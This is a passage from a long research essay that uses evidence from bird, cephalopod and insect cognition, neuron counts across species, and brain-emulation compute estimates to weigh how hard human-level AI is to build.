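2. On the next trial the raven takes the cap and then sees the person, who is now worth 1.2. The cap acquires a value of 0.24, a fifth of 1.2.
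3. Over many trials, the values of the person and the cap climb towards 6, and so does v for taking the cap.
4. In the test, the person is absent. The raven takes the cap anyway, because taking it now has a high v and the other objects have never led to food.
5. When the person comes back, the sight of them prompts the raven to hand over the cap.

The raven never has to imagine the person returning. The model also produces self-control. Lind gave the less attractive food a value of 2. If v has reached 6 for the cap and 2 for the food, the model chooses the cap over the food with probability e^6/(e^6 + e^2), or about 98%.

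Lind ran 500 simulated animals through the raven experiments and a 2006 study of apes by Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call. The simulations reproduced the main results, including the ravens' near-perfect scores when there was no delay. They also reproduced the apes' lower scores, which may have been due to the apes having less training and no chance to learn beforehand that the other objects were useless. But real ravens did better with the stone than simulated ones, and they more often chose the less attractive food over the cap. When Lind removed w and left only v, the model never learned to pick up the cap, because doing so brings no immediate food, and it took the food on the tray instead.

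The full model can also account for the evidence that Kabadayi and Osvath emphasise. The cap acquires its value during training, so the model predicts success on the first trial. It also predicts higher scores when there is no delay, because each correct choice is then rewarded immediately. The birds also took the no-delay test last, after receiving many rewards.

Lind showed that associative learning could have produced these results, but not that it did. A later experiment is harder to explain with the model. In 2020 Markus Boeckle and colleagues showed New Caledonian crows a baited device, offered them five objects five minutes later, and gave them access to the device ten minutes after that. Different devices needed different tools, and the crows chose the right tool for the device they had seen, ignoring tools that had been useful before. A single learned value for each tool cannot explain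 this, but a learned link between each tool and the sight of its device might, if the crows could remember the device for five minutes. Researchers still disagree about how to interpret the result.

Some bird abilities don't depend on learning. *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence*, a review of bird cognition, reports that chicks without any relevant experience can get around a barrier by first moving away from the object they want. This is evidence that association doesn't explain everything. But an innate ability may be specialised, so it is weak evidence of flexible cognition.

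If ravens do work as Lind suggests, intelligence looks easier to build. The learning rule fits on two lines, and Lind compares it to the methods that AI researchers have used to reach human level in video games and to beat people at Go and chess. However, the Go and chess programs also searched through possible future moves before choosing one, which Lind's model can't do. The model also starts with the world already divided into caps, people and food, and treats "take the cap" as a single action. A real raven has to recognise a cap from the light that reaches its eyes and coordinate its muscles to pick it up. The perception and movement that learning depends on may be harder to build than the learning itself.

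Lind's explanation would also make ravens less like people, who can compare several imagined futures before they act, and it would weaken the case for independent origins. Most vertebrates and invertebrates can learn in both Pavlovian and instrumental ways, so the learning rule in his explanation may be far older than ravens or apes. In that case, the separate evolution of "planning" in ravens might have added only greater curiosity and a larger repertoire of actions to a way of learning they share with most other animals.

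### Self-control in cuttlefish and problem-solving in octopuses

Cuttlefish are close relatives of octopuses. In 2021 Alexandra Schnell and colleagues gave them a version of the marshmallow test, in which a child can have one sweet now or two later. Each cuttlefish could eat a piece of prawn immediately or wait for a live shrimp, which it preferred, according to the University of Cambridge's *Cuttlefish show their intelligence by snubbing sub-standard snacks*. Two refused to take part, and the other six were all willing to wait. Their longest waits ranged from 50 to 130 seconds, according to Live Science's *Cuttlefish show self-control, pass 'marshmallow test'*.

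The team also ran a control in which the cuttlefish could see the shrimp but never get it. Schnell told Hakai Magazine that cuttlefish that had learned to always wait would wait here too, while those with flexible self-control would take the prawn. The cuttlefish waited only when waiting would get them the shrimp. This rules out a blanket habit of waiting, but an animal could still learn by association which signals mean that waiting will be rewarded. Lind suggests that waiting can be a rewarded action like any other, as when a cat learns to stalk its prey.

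Independent evidence indicates that learned value strongly influences what cuttlefish choose. They normally prefer two shrimps to one. In *Learned valuation during forage decision-making in cuttlefish*, researchers rewarded cuttlefish six times in a row for choosing one shrimp over none, then immediately offered them a choice between one shrimp and two. The cuttlefish more often chose one.

Ants can pass a similar test with about 250,000 neurons. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, describes an experiment in which ants learned to expect sugar at a distant spot and then found another drop on the way. When the nearer drop was only a quarter as rich, 69% of the ants went on to the distant one, and 96% did so after longer training. When the two drops were equally rich, 82% stopped at the nearer one, so the ants were not just following a habit. Either this kind of self-control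 needs only a very small brain, or the tests for ants, cuttlefish and ravens measure different things under the same name. Either way, passing such a test is poor evidence that an animal resembles an ape.

Octopuses have done well on tasks that change partway through. In *Pull or push?*, seven octopuses learned to get food from an L-shaped container and then had to bring the container through a tight hole in a clear partition. The researchers later changed the container's starting position and made the partition opaque. All seven solved every version. They slowed down after each change but recovered quickly. Trial and error probably played a part, but a fixed series of movements would have failed when the container started in a new position.

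*Octopus bimaculoides can learn to utilize a mirror to localize a reward* (Kieseler, 2026) reports that three wild-caught octopuses learned to use a mirror to find a live crab in a jar. After getting used to the mirror in their tank, they were shown the crab only in the mirror. They learned to turn around and go to its real location instead of lunging at the reflection, and succeeded in about 73% of trials. Kieseler believes they combined what they saw in the mirror with knowledge of the tank's layout. They might instead have learned that a crab in one part of the mirror means food in a particular place, without understanding reflection. Moving the mirror would help distinguish these explanations, because an octopus relying on a memorised link would then go to the wrong place.

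### What bumblebees learn from one another

In 2017 Olli Loukola and colleagues taught bumblebees to roll a small ball to the centre of a platform in exchange for sugar water. Other bees then watched a trained bee move the farthest of three balls, because the two nearer ones were stuck down. When the observers were tested with all three balls loose, most rolled the nearest one, even if it was a different colour from the ball they had seen move. Bees that saw a ball moved by a hidden magnet, or saw no demonstration, learned less well. The observers improved on what they saw, but they may not have understood the task. A bee that has learned to associate balls and the platform's centre with sugar may roll the nearest ball because it reaches that one first or because moving it takes the least effort.

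Bridges, Royka and colleagues used a harder task in *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* (2024). Their puzzle box held sugar water under a lid that turned when a bee pushed a red tab. A blue tab blocked the red one, so the bee first had to push the blue tab for no reward. Three colonies had access to closed boxes without a demonstrator, two for 36 hours over 12 days and one for 72 hours over 24 days, and no bee opened a box. The researchers could train demonstrators only by putting a temporary reward under the blue tab and gradually removing it. Yet 5 of 15 untrained bees learned the whole sequence after foraging alongside a demonstrator for at most about 13 hours.

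Bridges and colleagues offer a simple explanation. Some demonstrators made two separate pushes, while others squeezed between the tabs in one continuous movement. All five successful learners had watched a demonstrator that squeezed, and none of the five bees paired with a two-push demonstrator succeeded. Squeezing brings the unrewarded step closer to the sugar, which makes the two easier to associate. A bee that follows closely behind a squeezing demonstrator also makes much the same movements, so it may not need to imitate.

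Lind's model may also explain why the bees didn't solve the box alone. In the model, a red tab that is free to move should acquire value because it leads to sugar, and pushing the blue tab should then become worthwhile. But the model can learn this only if the animal sometimes pushes the blue tab, and during training the bees wouldn't touch it until the researchers put a reward there. *Bumblebees acquire alternative puzzle-box solutions via social learning* (Bridges, MaBouDi and colleagues, 2023) reports that some bees solved an easier, one-step box unaided. String-pulling, another one-step task, was harder to discover. AI Impacts reports that only 2 of 110 bees worked out on their own how to pull a string for a reward.

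Honeybees give better evidence of generality. AI Impacts describes experiments by Martin Giurfa and colleagues in which bees saw a colour at the entrance to a maze and learned to fly towards the same colour inside. When the researchers replaced the colours with striped patterns, the bees chose the matching pattern. Bees trained on smells could also apply the rule to colours. Across the experiments, the bees were right 70% to 80% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Learned associations with particular colours or smells can't explain this, but the bees may not have a concept of sameness. In 2018 Alex Cope and colleagues simulated a small network, based on the mushroom bodies in a bee's brain, whose neurons responded less strongly to a stimulus they had just responded to. The weaker response was enough to identify the matching item.

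### Whether intelligence is one trait

So far these experiments support only the claim that animals in all three lineages can solve some problems they did not evolve to solve. The argument from repeated evolution usually also assumes that intelligence is a single thing that all of them have to some degree. Researchers don't agree on what that thing would be. In *NSF Workshop Report*, a summary of a meeting of specialists on animals from flies to macaques, Gogola, Joyce and colleagues (2025) note that an earlier survey had collected at least 71 definitions of intelligence.

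Barton and Barrett (2025) argue in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* that brains have no separate, central, general-purpose reasoner that takes information from the senses and sends instructions to the muscles. In primates, for example, areas that process vision also take part in attention, working memory and handling numbers, and there is no clear boundary between seeing and thinking. If brains did have a separate reasoner, different lineages could evolve the same one with different bodies attached.

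Some of their evidence comes from experiments in which the body affects a supposedly mental ability. Infants who have repeatedly found a toy in one place often reach there again, even after watching someone hide it elsewhere. Psychologists have treated success on this test as a sign of a stable mental picture of the object. But infants who fail may pass if an experimenter stands them up or attaches weights to their arms. Neither change should matter if the test measured only the infant's mental picture.

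Barton and Barrett also criticise researchers for looking for human abilities in other animals and ranking the animals by how much they find. Some psychologists have called crows "feathered apes", and Barton and Barrett ask why nobody calls people wingless crows. They think it makes little sense to look for a lesser degree of human reasoning in an octopus, which has a soft body and most of its neurons in its arms. They reject the contrast between association and cognition, because associative learning can itself produce complex, goal-directed behaviour.

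Barton and Barrett accept that behaviour converges, and point out that the three groups that evolved complex, centralised brains (vertebrates, cephalopods and arthropods) are also the groups with complex movement. This is close to Moravec's explanation of why intelligence evolved in mobile animals. But if the neural mechanisms behind the behaviour differ as much as Barton and Barrett think, it is far from clear that adding more of what a crow's brain has would eventually produce human intelligence. Researchers also couldn't simply compare how many neurons two species need for "the same" ability.

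Barton and Barrett's case against shared mechanisms seems too strong for some abilities. Gogola and colleagues describe similarities between crows and primates in the circuits and molecules that support working memory, which holds information in mind for a few seconds. Crows and primates have very different bodies, so working memory, at least, seems to depend less on the body than Barton and Barrett's argument implies.

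A general factor would be further evidence against them. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call whatever accounts for this the general factor, or g. Researchers have looked for something like it within other species:

- *Waiting for a better possibility*, a study of self-control in the crow family, cites research in which chimpanzees with more self-control did better across a set of 13 tasks. The study itself found that Eurasian jays that did well on one of five cognitive tasks tended to do well on the rest, and could wait longer for food.
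- In 2003 Louis Matzel and colleagues gave 56 mice five different learning tasks, and a single factor accounted for 38% of the variation in their scores.
- Schnell's cuttlefish also took a learning test, in which they had to connect a colour with food and then adjust when the rewarded colour changed. Those that learned faster also waited longer for the shrimp, but a pattern among six animals could easily be chance.

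These correlations show that some individuals are better all-round performers than others of their species. They may be cleverer, or they may be healthier, calmer or hungrier. Even a true general factor in jays need not be the same as the one in mice. Fit people tend to be both faster and stronger than unfit people, and the same is probably true of crabs, but their strength comes from different anatomy.

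Comparisons between species test more directly how general animal intelligence is. In 2011 Simon Reader, Yfke Hager and Kevin Laland collected published reports of tool use, innovation, social learning, deception and difficult feeding methods in 62 primate species, and found that a single factor explained about 65% of the variation. This suggests that primate species differ in something general, but they all inherited the same kind of brain, so the result can't show that the same factor extends to birds or octopuses.

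A wider comparison by Evan MacLean and colleagues tested 567 animals from 36 species, including birds and mammals. One of the two tasks was the hidden-object test that infants often fail. In the other, the animal had to reach around the side of a transparent tube instead of grabbing at the food inside. Species with larger brains generally did better. However, the psychologist Michael Beran objects in *The comparative science of "self-control"* that the tasks do not reveal how self-control evolved. Barton and Barrett add that the species differ greatly in how well they see and follow a human hand. Two tasks are also too few to establish a general factor.

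The psychologist Euan Macphail argued that once researchers allow for differences in senses, movement and motivation, they have no good evidence that any non-human vertebrate is more intelligent than another. Few researchers now go that far. But if he were right, the abilities of ravens would date back to the earliest vertebrates rather than having evolved separately in birds.

### Whether an animal's method could reach human level

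Even if crows and octopuses have a general ability to solve problems, the methods behind it might not scale. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate this concern with traditional chess programs, which play better on faster computers but couldn't hold a conversation with any amount of computing power. They conclude that the more we doubt an animal's methods would scale, the less weight we should give to its separate evolution.

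In 2017 DeepMind used one learning method, AlphaZero, to master chess, shogi and Go. Each game needed its own trained network, which was as narrow as earlier chess programs, but the learning method was more general. The same distinction between a skill and the process that produces it applies to animals. A raven's skill with bottle caps won't grow into mathematics, and the important question is whether the process by which the raven acquired it could support much more.

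If that process is the one in Lind's model, its weakness is that an animal learns only from what it has tried, and the number of possible sequences grows very quickly with their length. An animal with five actions has 25 possible sequences of two steps, but almost ten million of ten. It can avoid most of this search by learning the last step first and working backwards, as long as it is often near the reward. In the raven and bumblebee experiments, people arranged this by teaching the animals to use the stone, the cap or the red tab before expecting anything harder. An animal that could try out sequences in its imagination would depend much less on such help. Whether crows can do this therefore matters a great deal for the argument, and the experiments have not settled it.

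No bird or octopus has reached human-level intelligence, but this is only weak evidence that their methods cannot scale. Shulman and Bostrom point out that greater intelligence often requires more energy and slower development, and that short-lived animals have less time to benefit from it. Most octopuses live for only a year or two, and a bird with a much heavier brain would struggle to fly. Natural selection may have stopped enlarging these brains for reasons that wouldn't apply to a machine.

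Shulman and Bostrom still think that these animals should make us somewhat more confident that AI is feasible. Our belief that intelligence is hard to evolve is the sum of our beliefs in the particular ways it could be hard. Evolving complex learning, memory and tool use from a very simple nervous system might have been one of the obstacles, and the octopus is good evidence that it was not an extreme one. That evidence holds even if octopus brains could never be extended to human level, but it leaves open how hard the remaining steps are.

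## Whether neuron number or brain organisation matters more

If birds and monkeys with equal numbers of neurons are equally intelligent, the number of neurons probably matters more than their arrangement, and engineers may have several designs to choose from as long as they build a large enough system. If the monkeys are much more intelligent, the mammalian layout probably has some advantage that engineers would need to find. To test this, researchers have to count neurons and measure intelligence in animals with differently organised brains. They can now count neurons fairly reliably, but measuring intelligence is much harder.

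### Counting neurons

Researchers long used brain size as a substitute for neuron number, although neurons vary greatly in size. In 2005 Suzana Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent published a quick way to count them, the isotropic fractionator. It has four steps:

1. Researchers cut a preserved brain into its main parts and grind each part in detergent, which breaks up the cells but leaves their nuclei whole.
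2. They add a dye that makes DNA glow, and stir the liquid until the nuclei are evenly spread.
3. They count the nuclei in several tiny samples and scale up to the whole volume. Each cell has one nucleus, so this gives the number of cells.
4. They add an antibody that sticks to a protein in the nuclei of neurons, and check at least 500 nuclei to find out what share of the cells are neurons.

The method destroys all evidence of how the neurons were connected.

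Olkowicz, Kocourek and colleagues (2016), in *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain*, counted neurons in the brains of 28 bird species. Parrots and songbirds (which include crows) had on average twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same mass. Lewis (2016), in *Bird Brains Have Numerous Neurons*, gives ranges of 227 million to 3.14 billion neurons for parrots and 136 million to 2.17 billion for songbirds. Lewis describes these as counts for the pallium, but they appear to be totals for the whole brain.

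Parrots and crows also have an unusually large share of their neurons in the pallium. *Parrots have evolved a primate-like telencephalic-midbrain-cerebellar circuit* uses the same data and reports that parrots have 1.6 neurons in the pallium for each one in the cerebellum, compared with 0.98 for songbirds and 0.26 for mammals. As a result, a macaw has more forebrain neurons than a macaque, even though its brain is about the size of a walnut and the macaque's is about the size of a lemon, according to Vanderbilt University's *Study gives new meaning to the term ‘bird brain’* (2016).

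In most mammals, neurons get larger as the brain grows, and anatomists thought this was unavoidable because the neurons had to connect over longer distances. Herculano-Houzel, who worked on the bird study, thinks birds avoid it by keeping most neurons small and connected to nearby neurons, while a few grow large enough to reach distant regions.

### Four changes in 300 million years

*The evolution of brain neuron numbers in amniotes* (Kverková, Marhounová and colleagues, 2022) compiles neuron counts for 251 species, including new counts for 107 reptiles and 37 birds. Birds and mammals have about 20 times as many neurons as reptiles of the same body mass. A 90-kilogram Nile crocodile has about 83 million neurons, half as many as a goldcrest, a bird that weighs less than five grams.

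The group then fitted a model in which the relationship between brain mass and neuron number could change on any branch of the family tree. The data supported only four major changes: two with the origins of mammals and birds, one in monkeys and apes, and one in the core land birds, which include parrots, songbirds, owls and hawks. In the best-fitting model, monkeys, apes and core land birds now share the same relationship, although their brains are organised differently. Kverková and colleagues call the increases in neuron number "stepping stones" in the evolution of intelligence, though they expect that studying more species might reveal further changes.

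The fourth change is a step towards intelligence but does not guarantee it. Owls and hawks share this change with crows and parrots, but they are not known for solving new problems.

It is also unclear why the changes were so few. Neurons use a lot of energy even at rest, and Kverková and colleagues suggest that birds and mammals could support more of them once they had become warm-blooded and had to eat more anyway. Caspar, Gutiérrez-Ibáñez and colleagues (2025), in *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues*, object that many extinct animals were probably warm-blooded and still had small brains. One group of dinosaurs, the ceratosaurs, seems to have stayed warm-blooded and small-brained for about 150 million years. If Caspar and colleagues are right, having more energy was not enough to produce a large brain. Either most of these animals would have gained little from more neurons, or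 something else prevented them from evolving more.

### Parrots and monkeys with equal numbers of neurons

Tegan McCaslin tried to compare the two layouts at equal neuron counts for the project AI Impacts, which described the study in *Investigation into the relationship between neuron count and intelligence* (2019). McCaslin paired the squirrel monkey with the blue-and-yellow macaw (about 3.2 and 3.1 billion neurons) and the owl monkey with the grey parrot (about 1.5 and 1.6 billion). If one layout were far better, an animal with that layout and about half as many neurons might even outperform an animal with the other layout.

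Few laboratory tests have included both birds and primates, so McCaslin collected published field observations of the four animals and their closest relatives. She summarised them by type of behaviour and, where she could, removed clues to whether the animal was a bird or a monkey. Participants rated how cognitively complex each behaviour seemed and how much each type of behaviour revealed about intelligence.

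The 83 reported participants seem to come from two groups. One was a panel of six, McCaslin and five others, including Carl Shulman. They rated eight types of behaviour and generally put the squirrel monkey slightly ahead of the macaw, the grey parrot third and the owl monkey last. The other group was the 77 online workers left after McCaslin excluded those who had misunderstood the instructions. They rated four types of behaviour, with the results below. A positive number means the first animal scored higher, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

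| Behaviour | Squirrel monkey minus owl monkey | Macaw minus grey parrot | Squirrel monkey minus macaw | Owl monkey minus grey parrot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 3.7* | 3.6* | 0.1 | No reports for either |
| Navigation and shelter | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1.0* | 1.0* |
| Social behaviour | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.8 | −0.9* |
| Care of young | Not measured | −0.4 | 0.1 | Not measured |

The first two columns compare animals with the same brain layout but different numbers of neurons, and the last two compare animals with different layouts but similar numbers. The workers rated the monkeys higher on navigation and the parrots somewhat higher on social behaviour, so neither layout did better overall. Tool use, which they considered the best evidence of intelligence, strongly favoured the larger-brained animals. AI Impacts concludes that the data are weak evidence that birds and primates with similar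 neuron numbers have similar abilities.

Even "weakly" may be too strong. The advantage of the larger brains comes entirely from tool use. In the other categories, no comparison within the monkeys or within the parrots was significant, and the owl monkey beat the macaw on navigation by 1.5 points. The tool-use scores depend on an absence of reports. McCaslin found no account of wild owl monkeys or grey parrots using tools, but captive grey parrots can use them, and few people have studied either animal in the wild. Much of the grey parrot material came from two sources by the same author.

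The method also hasn't been tested on animals whose ranking is already known, such as humans and chimpanzees. McCaslin trusts it because people can judge each other's intelligence to some extent. In one experiment, strangers watched short videos of people reading aloud, and their ratings correlated at 0.38 with the readers' test scores. Judging an unfamiliar animal from a written summary may be harder. With ratings this noisy, the lack of a clear difference between birds and monkeys is only slight evidence that they are equal.

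Matching animals by total neurons is also a problem because parrots have a larger share of their neurons in the pallium than mammals do. The macaw therefore probably has more pallial neurons than the squirrel monkey. If cognition depends mostly on the pallium, equal performance would mean that the monkey gets more out of each pallial neuron.

### Testing neuron number against ability

A larger study by Sol Rueda, Olkowicz and colleagues, *Neuron numbers link innovativeness with both absolute and relative brain size*, has since tested whether neuron number predicts behaviour among birds. It compared neuron counts for 99 species with a database of more than 4,400 reports of wild birds eating a new food or trying a new way of feeding, allowing for the tendency of related species to be alike. Species with more neurons in the pallium innovated more, especially in their feeding techniques. The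 number of neurons in the brainstem, which is less involved in cognition, predicted innovation less well. Species with more densely packed neurons innovated less, so dense packing seems to help only by making room for more neurons.

Caspar and colleagues know of no other study that combines actual neuron counts with statistics that account for how closely species are related. The study is good evidence that neuron number matters among animals with the same basic brain layout. But it covers only birds and one kind of behaviour, so it can't show whether a bird neuron contributes as much to intelligence as a monkey neuron.

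The location of neurons also matters. *High associative neuron numbers could drive cognitive performance* (2022) compares crows with chickens, pigeons and ostriches. The ostrich has the largest brain of any bird and about as many neurons in its pallium as a crow, yet it is not known for remarkable cognition. But crows have about twice as many neurons in the associative areas, which combine information from several senses.

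Neuron number predicts intelligence less well across brains with different layouts. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports that ravens performed much like great apes on a broad set of tests. A raven has about two billion neurons in its whole brain, while *The elephant brain in numbers* estimates that a chimpanzee has about eight billion in its cortex alone. Perhaps each bird neuron contributes more, or perhaps the tests were too easy to show what the ape's extra neurons add.

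Parrots are a problem for the theory too. Macaws have more neurons than ravens, but parrots did worse than ravens on the transparent-tube test. *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation* suggests that the tube test may be a poor measure of self-control in parrots, which can wait a long time for a better reward.

If extra neurons make an animal more intelligent, individuals with more neurons should also be more intelligent than others of their species. Caspar and colleagues describe the evidence for this as mixed. Guppies bred for large brains have more neurons and do better on some tests, but a study of laboratory mice found no link between neuron number and performance. In people, indirect measures of neuron number are moderately associated with intelligence, but the association differs between men and women.

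*The uniqueness of the human brain* reviews three studies that counted neurons in the human cortex. In each study, some people had at least twice as many neurons as others. Some of that variation may be measurement error. But if most of it is real, doubling the number of neurons matters much less for intelligence among people than it seems to between species, perhaps because species with more neurons also differ in other ways.

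### Elephants, whales and the cerebellum

Counting only cortical neurons gives elephants a much more plausible intelligence ranking than counting all their neurons. African elephants have about three times as many neurons as people, so they would be far ahead of us if total neuron number determined intelligence. But only 5.6 billion of an elephant's neurons are in the cortex, and nearly all the rest are in the cerebellum. The human cortex has about 16 billion. By cortical neurons, elephants rank between monkeys and great apes.

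Whales used to be harder to reconcile with the view that neuron number matters more, because researchers had estimated 12.8 billion cortical neurons for the minke whale and more than 37 billion for the pilot whale, over twice the human number. They used stereology, in which a researcher counts cells in small windows on thin slices of the brain and scales up. Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, counted one whale's neurons with a different method, the isotropic fractionator, cutting half of its cortex into 148 blocks. They found only 3.2 billion neurons in the cortex and 54 billion in the cerebellum.

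Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues attribute the earlier figure to poor sampling. The older study of minke whales used 12 or 13 slices out of more than 3,000 and counted at most 215 neurons per brain. They estimate that its average counting window held less than one neuron. Each window would have held many more of the brain's other cells, and the two methods roughly agree on those, which suggests that the new method was not simply missing cells. Caspar and colleagues had cited whales as evidence against neuron number, but withdrew the argument after seeing the new count. However, the new count comes from a single animal, and the figure of about three billion for the pilot whale is a prediction from related mammals.

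Counting only cortical neurons resolves both cases, but it would be a weak test if researchers chose the cortex because it gave the ranking they expected. However, there are independent reasons to treat the cerebellum differently. Most of its neurons are very small, and AI Impacts reports that they use about a tenth as much energy as neurons in the cortex. Kverková and colleagues also found that the extra neurons of core land birds are in the forebrain, with no matching increase in the cerebellum.

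The cerebellum probably contributes to cognition, at least in mammals. Barton and Barrett point out that it expanded faster than the neocortex in several branches of the ape family. If some of its neurons help an animal think, a count of cortical neurons leaves them out, while a total count gives them the same weight as cortical neurons, which use ten times as much energy.

Body size complicates the comparison. Caspar and colleagues calculate that body size explains about 80% of the variation in forebrain neuron number among mammals, and 60% among birds. Ravens and people have roughly the number expected for their body size within their own groups. Many forebrain neurons may therefore be needed to control a larger body and process its sensory input. A macaw and a squirrel monkey with the same number of forebrain neurons could have different numbers left over for solving problems. Nobody knows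 how to separate the two uses, and Barton and Barrett would say that they are not separate.

### Connections and very small brains

A neuron count also leaves out the connections, where brains store much of what they learn. If two brains each had three billion neurons, but one had 1,000 synapses per neuron and the other had 7,000, the first would have three trillion synapses and the second 21 trillion. The isotropic fractionator would give the same neuron count for both. *Artificial selection on brain size leads to matching changes*, a study of guppies, also lists the distance between neurons, the speed of their signals and the variety of cell types among the things that affect a brain's capacity. Its researchers count neurons because neuron number is currently the easiest of these factors to measure.

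In some fish, connections may matter more than the number of cells. Some wrasses use rocks as anvils to break open shellfish. *Different ways of evolving tool-using brains in teleosts and amniotes* reports that parts of their brains, including the forebrain, are larger than in other fish but don't hold a larger share of the brain's cells. Much of the extra volume consists of nerve fibres that join the pallium to the inferior lobe, which birds and mammals lack. This skill is narrower than those of crows, but the wrasses seem to have acquired it by adding connections.

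Insects can do a lot with very few neurons. Live Science's *Bigger Brains Not Always Smarter* describes a review in which Lars Chittka and Jeremy Niven report that honeybees can count, categorise objects and tell symmetrical shapes from asymmetrical ones. A raven has about 2,000 times as many neurons as a bee. Chittka and Niven suggest that even advanced thinking may need only a small number of neurons, and that many increases in brain size sharpen the senses or make movements more precise.

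This is strong evidence that some apparently advanced tasks can be done with few neurons, but weaker evidence that neuron number doesn't matter. An animal with a small circuit for each task may still be unable to handle many unfamiliar tasks. A larger brain may store more, make finer distinctions or learn a wider range of things, and tests of one skill at a time are likely to miss that difference.

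### How many layouts could work

Crows and parrots solve problems about as well as many primates do, so flexible cognition doesn't require a neocortex. The mammalian layout also seems unlikely to be enormously better per neuron, since ravens do so well with so few neurons. The data are still consistent with a moderate advantage for either the mammalian or the bird layout, such as a factor of two or three.

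The two layouts are also more similar than they look under a microscope. *Connectomes*, a review of brain wiring, describes a map of the main connections in a pigeon's forebrain. Like maps of mammalian brains, the map divides into modules linked by a few highly connected hubs. Gogola and colleagues add that parts of the bird pallium that process sensory information show signs of layers and columns. If brains work because of those features, bird and mammal brains are versions of the same design.

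McCaslin (2019), in *Primates vs birds*, writes that equal performance by the two groups would not mean brains are easy to get right, because evolution might have "happened to stumble into two independent solutions". To estimate what share of possible brain layouts work, we would also need to know how many fail. We can't learn this from living animals, because natural selection removes designs that do badly and most others never evolve. Two successes could occur whether half of all layouts work or only a handful do. An engineer who chose a layout at random would have good prospects in the first case and almost none in the second, but one who copied a known success could do well in either.

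We also don't know whether the bird layout would keep working at a much larger size. No living bird has more neurons than a fairly small monkey. This may be because heavy brains make flying difficult, but AI Impacts notes that the layout itself could also be what limits them. The octopus, whose brain layout is far more different, could provide a third case, but most of its neurons are in its arms, and nobody has compared it with a bird or mammal that has a similar number of neurons in its brain.

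## The compute needed to run a brain

Neuron counts help researchers compare animals, but to estimate running compute from a count, researchers must also decide how many operations per second to assign to each neuron. Most attempts start with the human brain because it is known to support human-level intelligence. The brain-emulation anchor is an estimate of the compute that general AI needs, based on the compute required to simulate a human brain at a chosen level of detail. In one set of estimates, tracking every molecule in a brain would take 10^28 times as much compute as tracking the average activity of groups of neurons.

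### Levels of detail

Those estimates come from *Whole Brain Emulation*, a 2008 roadmap that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom wrote for the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford. They describe eleven levels of detail and give a FLOP/s figure for eight of them:

| Level | What the program tracks | FLOP/s for a human brain |
|---|---|---|
| Network of neuron groups | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 |
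| Spiking neural network | When each neuron fires, and the state of each synapse | 10^18 |
| Electrophysiology | Voltages, currents and ion channels in each part of a neuron | 10^22 |
| Metabolome | Also the concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules | 10^25 |
| Proteome | Also the concentrations of proteins and the activity of genes | 10^26 |
| Protein states | Also how proteins join into complexes | 10^27 |
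| Protein locations | Also where the complexes are inside the cell | 10^30 |
| Single molecules | The position and movement of every molecule | 10^43 |

Each figure is roughly the number of things to track, times the operations needed to update each one, times the updates per second. At the coarsest level in the table, 10^13 connections each need one operation 100 times a second, which gives 10^15 FLOP/s. For the spiking network, the roadmap lists 10^15 connections, ten operations per update and 1,000 updates per second. Their product is 10^19 FLOP/s, ten times the published figure, but an error of that size is small compared with the gaps between levels.

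A program that simulates a brain can leave out fine detail only if the brain's larger-scale behaviour doesn't depend on it. Sandberg and Bostrom call this condition scale separation. Computers meet it, so one computer can imitate another by tracking its bits and ignoring the currents in its circuits. In turbulent water, however, tiny swirls can change the whole flow. If brains were like turbulent water in this respect, a program with any manageable level of detail would fail to reproduce them.

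Sandberg and Bostrom asked the experts at a workshop which level of detail would be enough to emulate a brain. Most chose a level between the spiking network and the metabolome, a range of 10^18 to 10^25 FLOP/s. Two thought that coarser models might be enough, and two thought that early emulations might need protein states or locations. Seventeen years later, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) still described the necessary level of detail as unresolved.

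### Copying a brain and matching its performance

Zanichelli and colleagues define an emulation as a system that behaves like a brain because the same chain of causes operates inside it. A simulation, in their terms, only has to produce the same outputs. For example, a language model trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer's style well. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary left out, it would probably invent one, while an emulation of the writer's brain would either have the memory or lack it.

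In Open Philanthropy's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), Joe Carlsmith tried to estimate how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any cognitive task a human brain can, given the right software. That software could work quite differently from a brain and wouldn't need to contain any person's memories. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and used four methods.

He relied most on the mechanistic method, which adds up the cost of modelling the brain's signals. Carlsmith reasons that a process inside a cell affects performance only if it changes the signals that the cell sends to other cells. A model that gets those signals right can therefore omit most of the cell's chemistry. The main signal is a spike, a brief electrical pulse that travels along a neuron to its synapses. The calculation has four steps:

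1. The human brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses. If neurons fire 0.1 to 1 times a second on average, 10^13 to 10^15 spikes arrive at synapses every second.
2. Modelling the effect of each arrival takes 1 to 100 FLOP, so the synapses need 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.
3. The brain has about 10^11 neurons, and working out when each one fires takes 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s. This also comes to 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.
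4. Learning, and slower signals such as those carried by diffusing chemicals, probably fit within the same budget.

The result is well below the roadmap's 10^18 for a spiking network, mainly because the roadmap's program updates every connection 1,000 times a second, even when the connection is inactive. Carlsmith counts computation at a synapse only when a spike arrives, which by his figures happens at most once a second. Zanichelli and colleagues also find that updating synapses only when spikes arrive reduces the computation by orders of magnitude. The reduction would be smaller if synapses changed in important ways between spikes, or if tracking the spikes took too much computation.

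The functional method takes a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, and scales up the compute that job requires to the whole brain. Moravec estimated that the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, does the equivalent of 10^9 calculations per second. The whole brain is between 10^3 and 10^6 times larger, depending on whether one compares mass, neurons, synapses or something else, so it would need 10^12 to 10^15 calculations per second. Moravec assumed the retina only detects edges and motion, but it also anticipates movement and adapts to changes in light. Neural networks that predict the retina's output more fully use 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, which would imply 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s for the brain.

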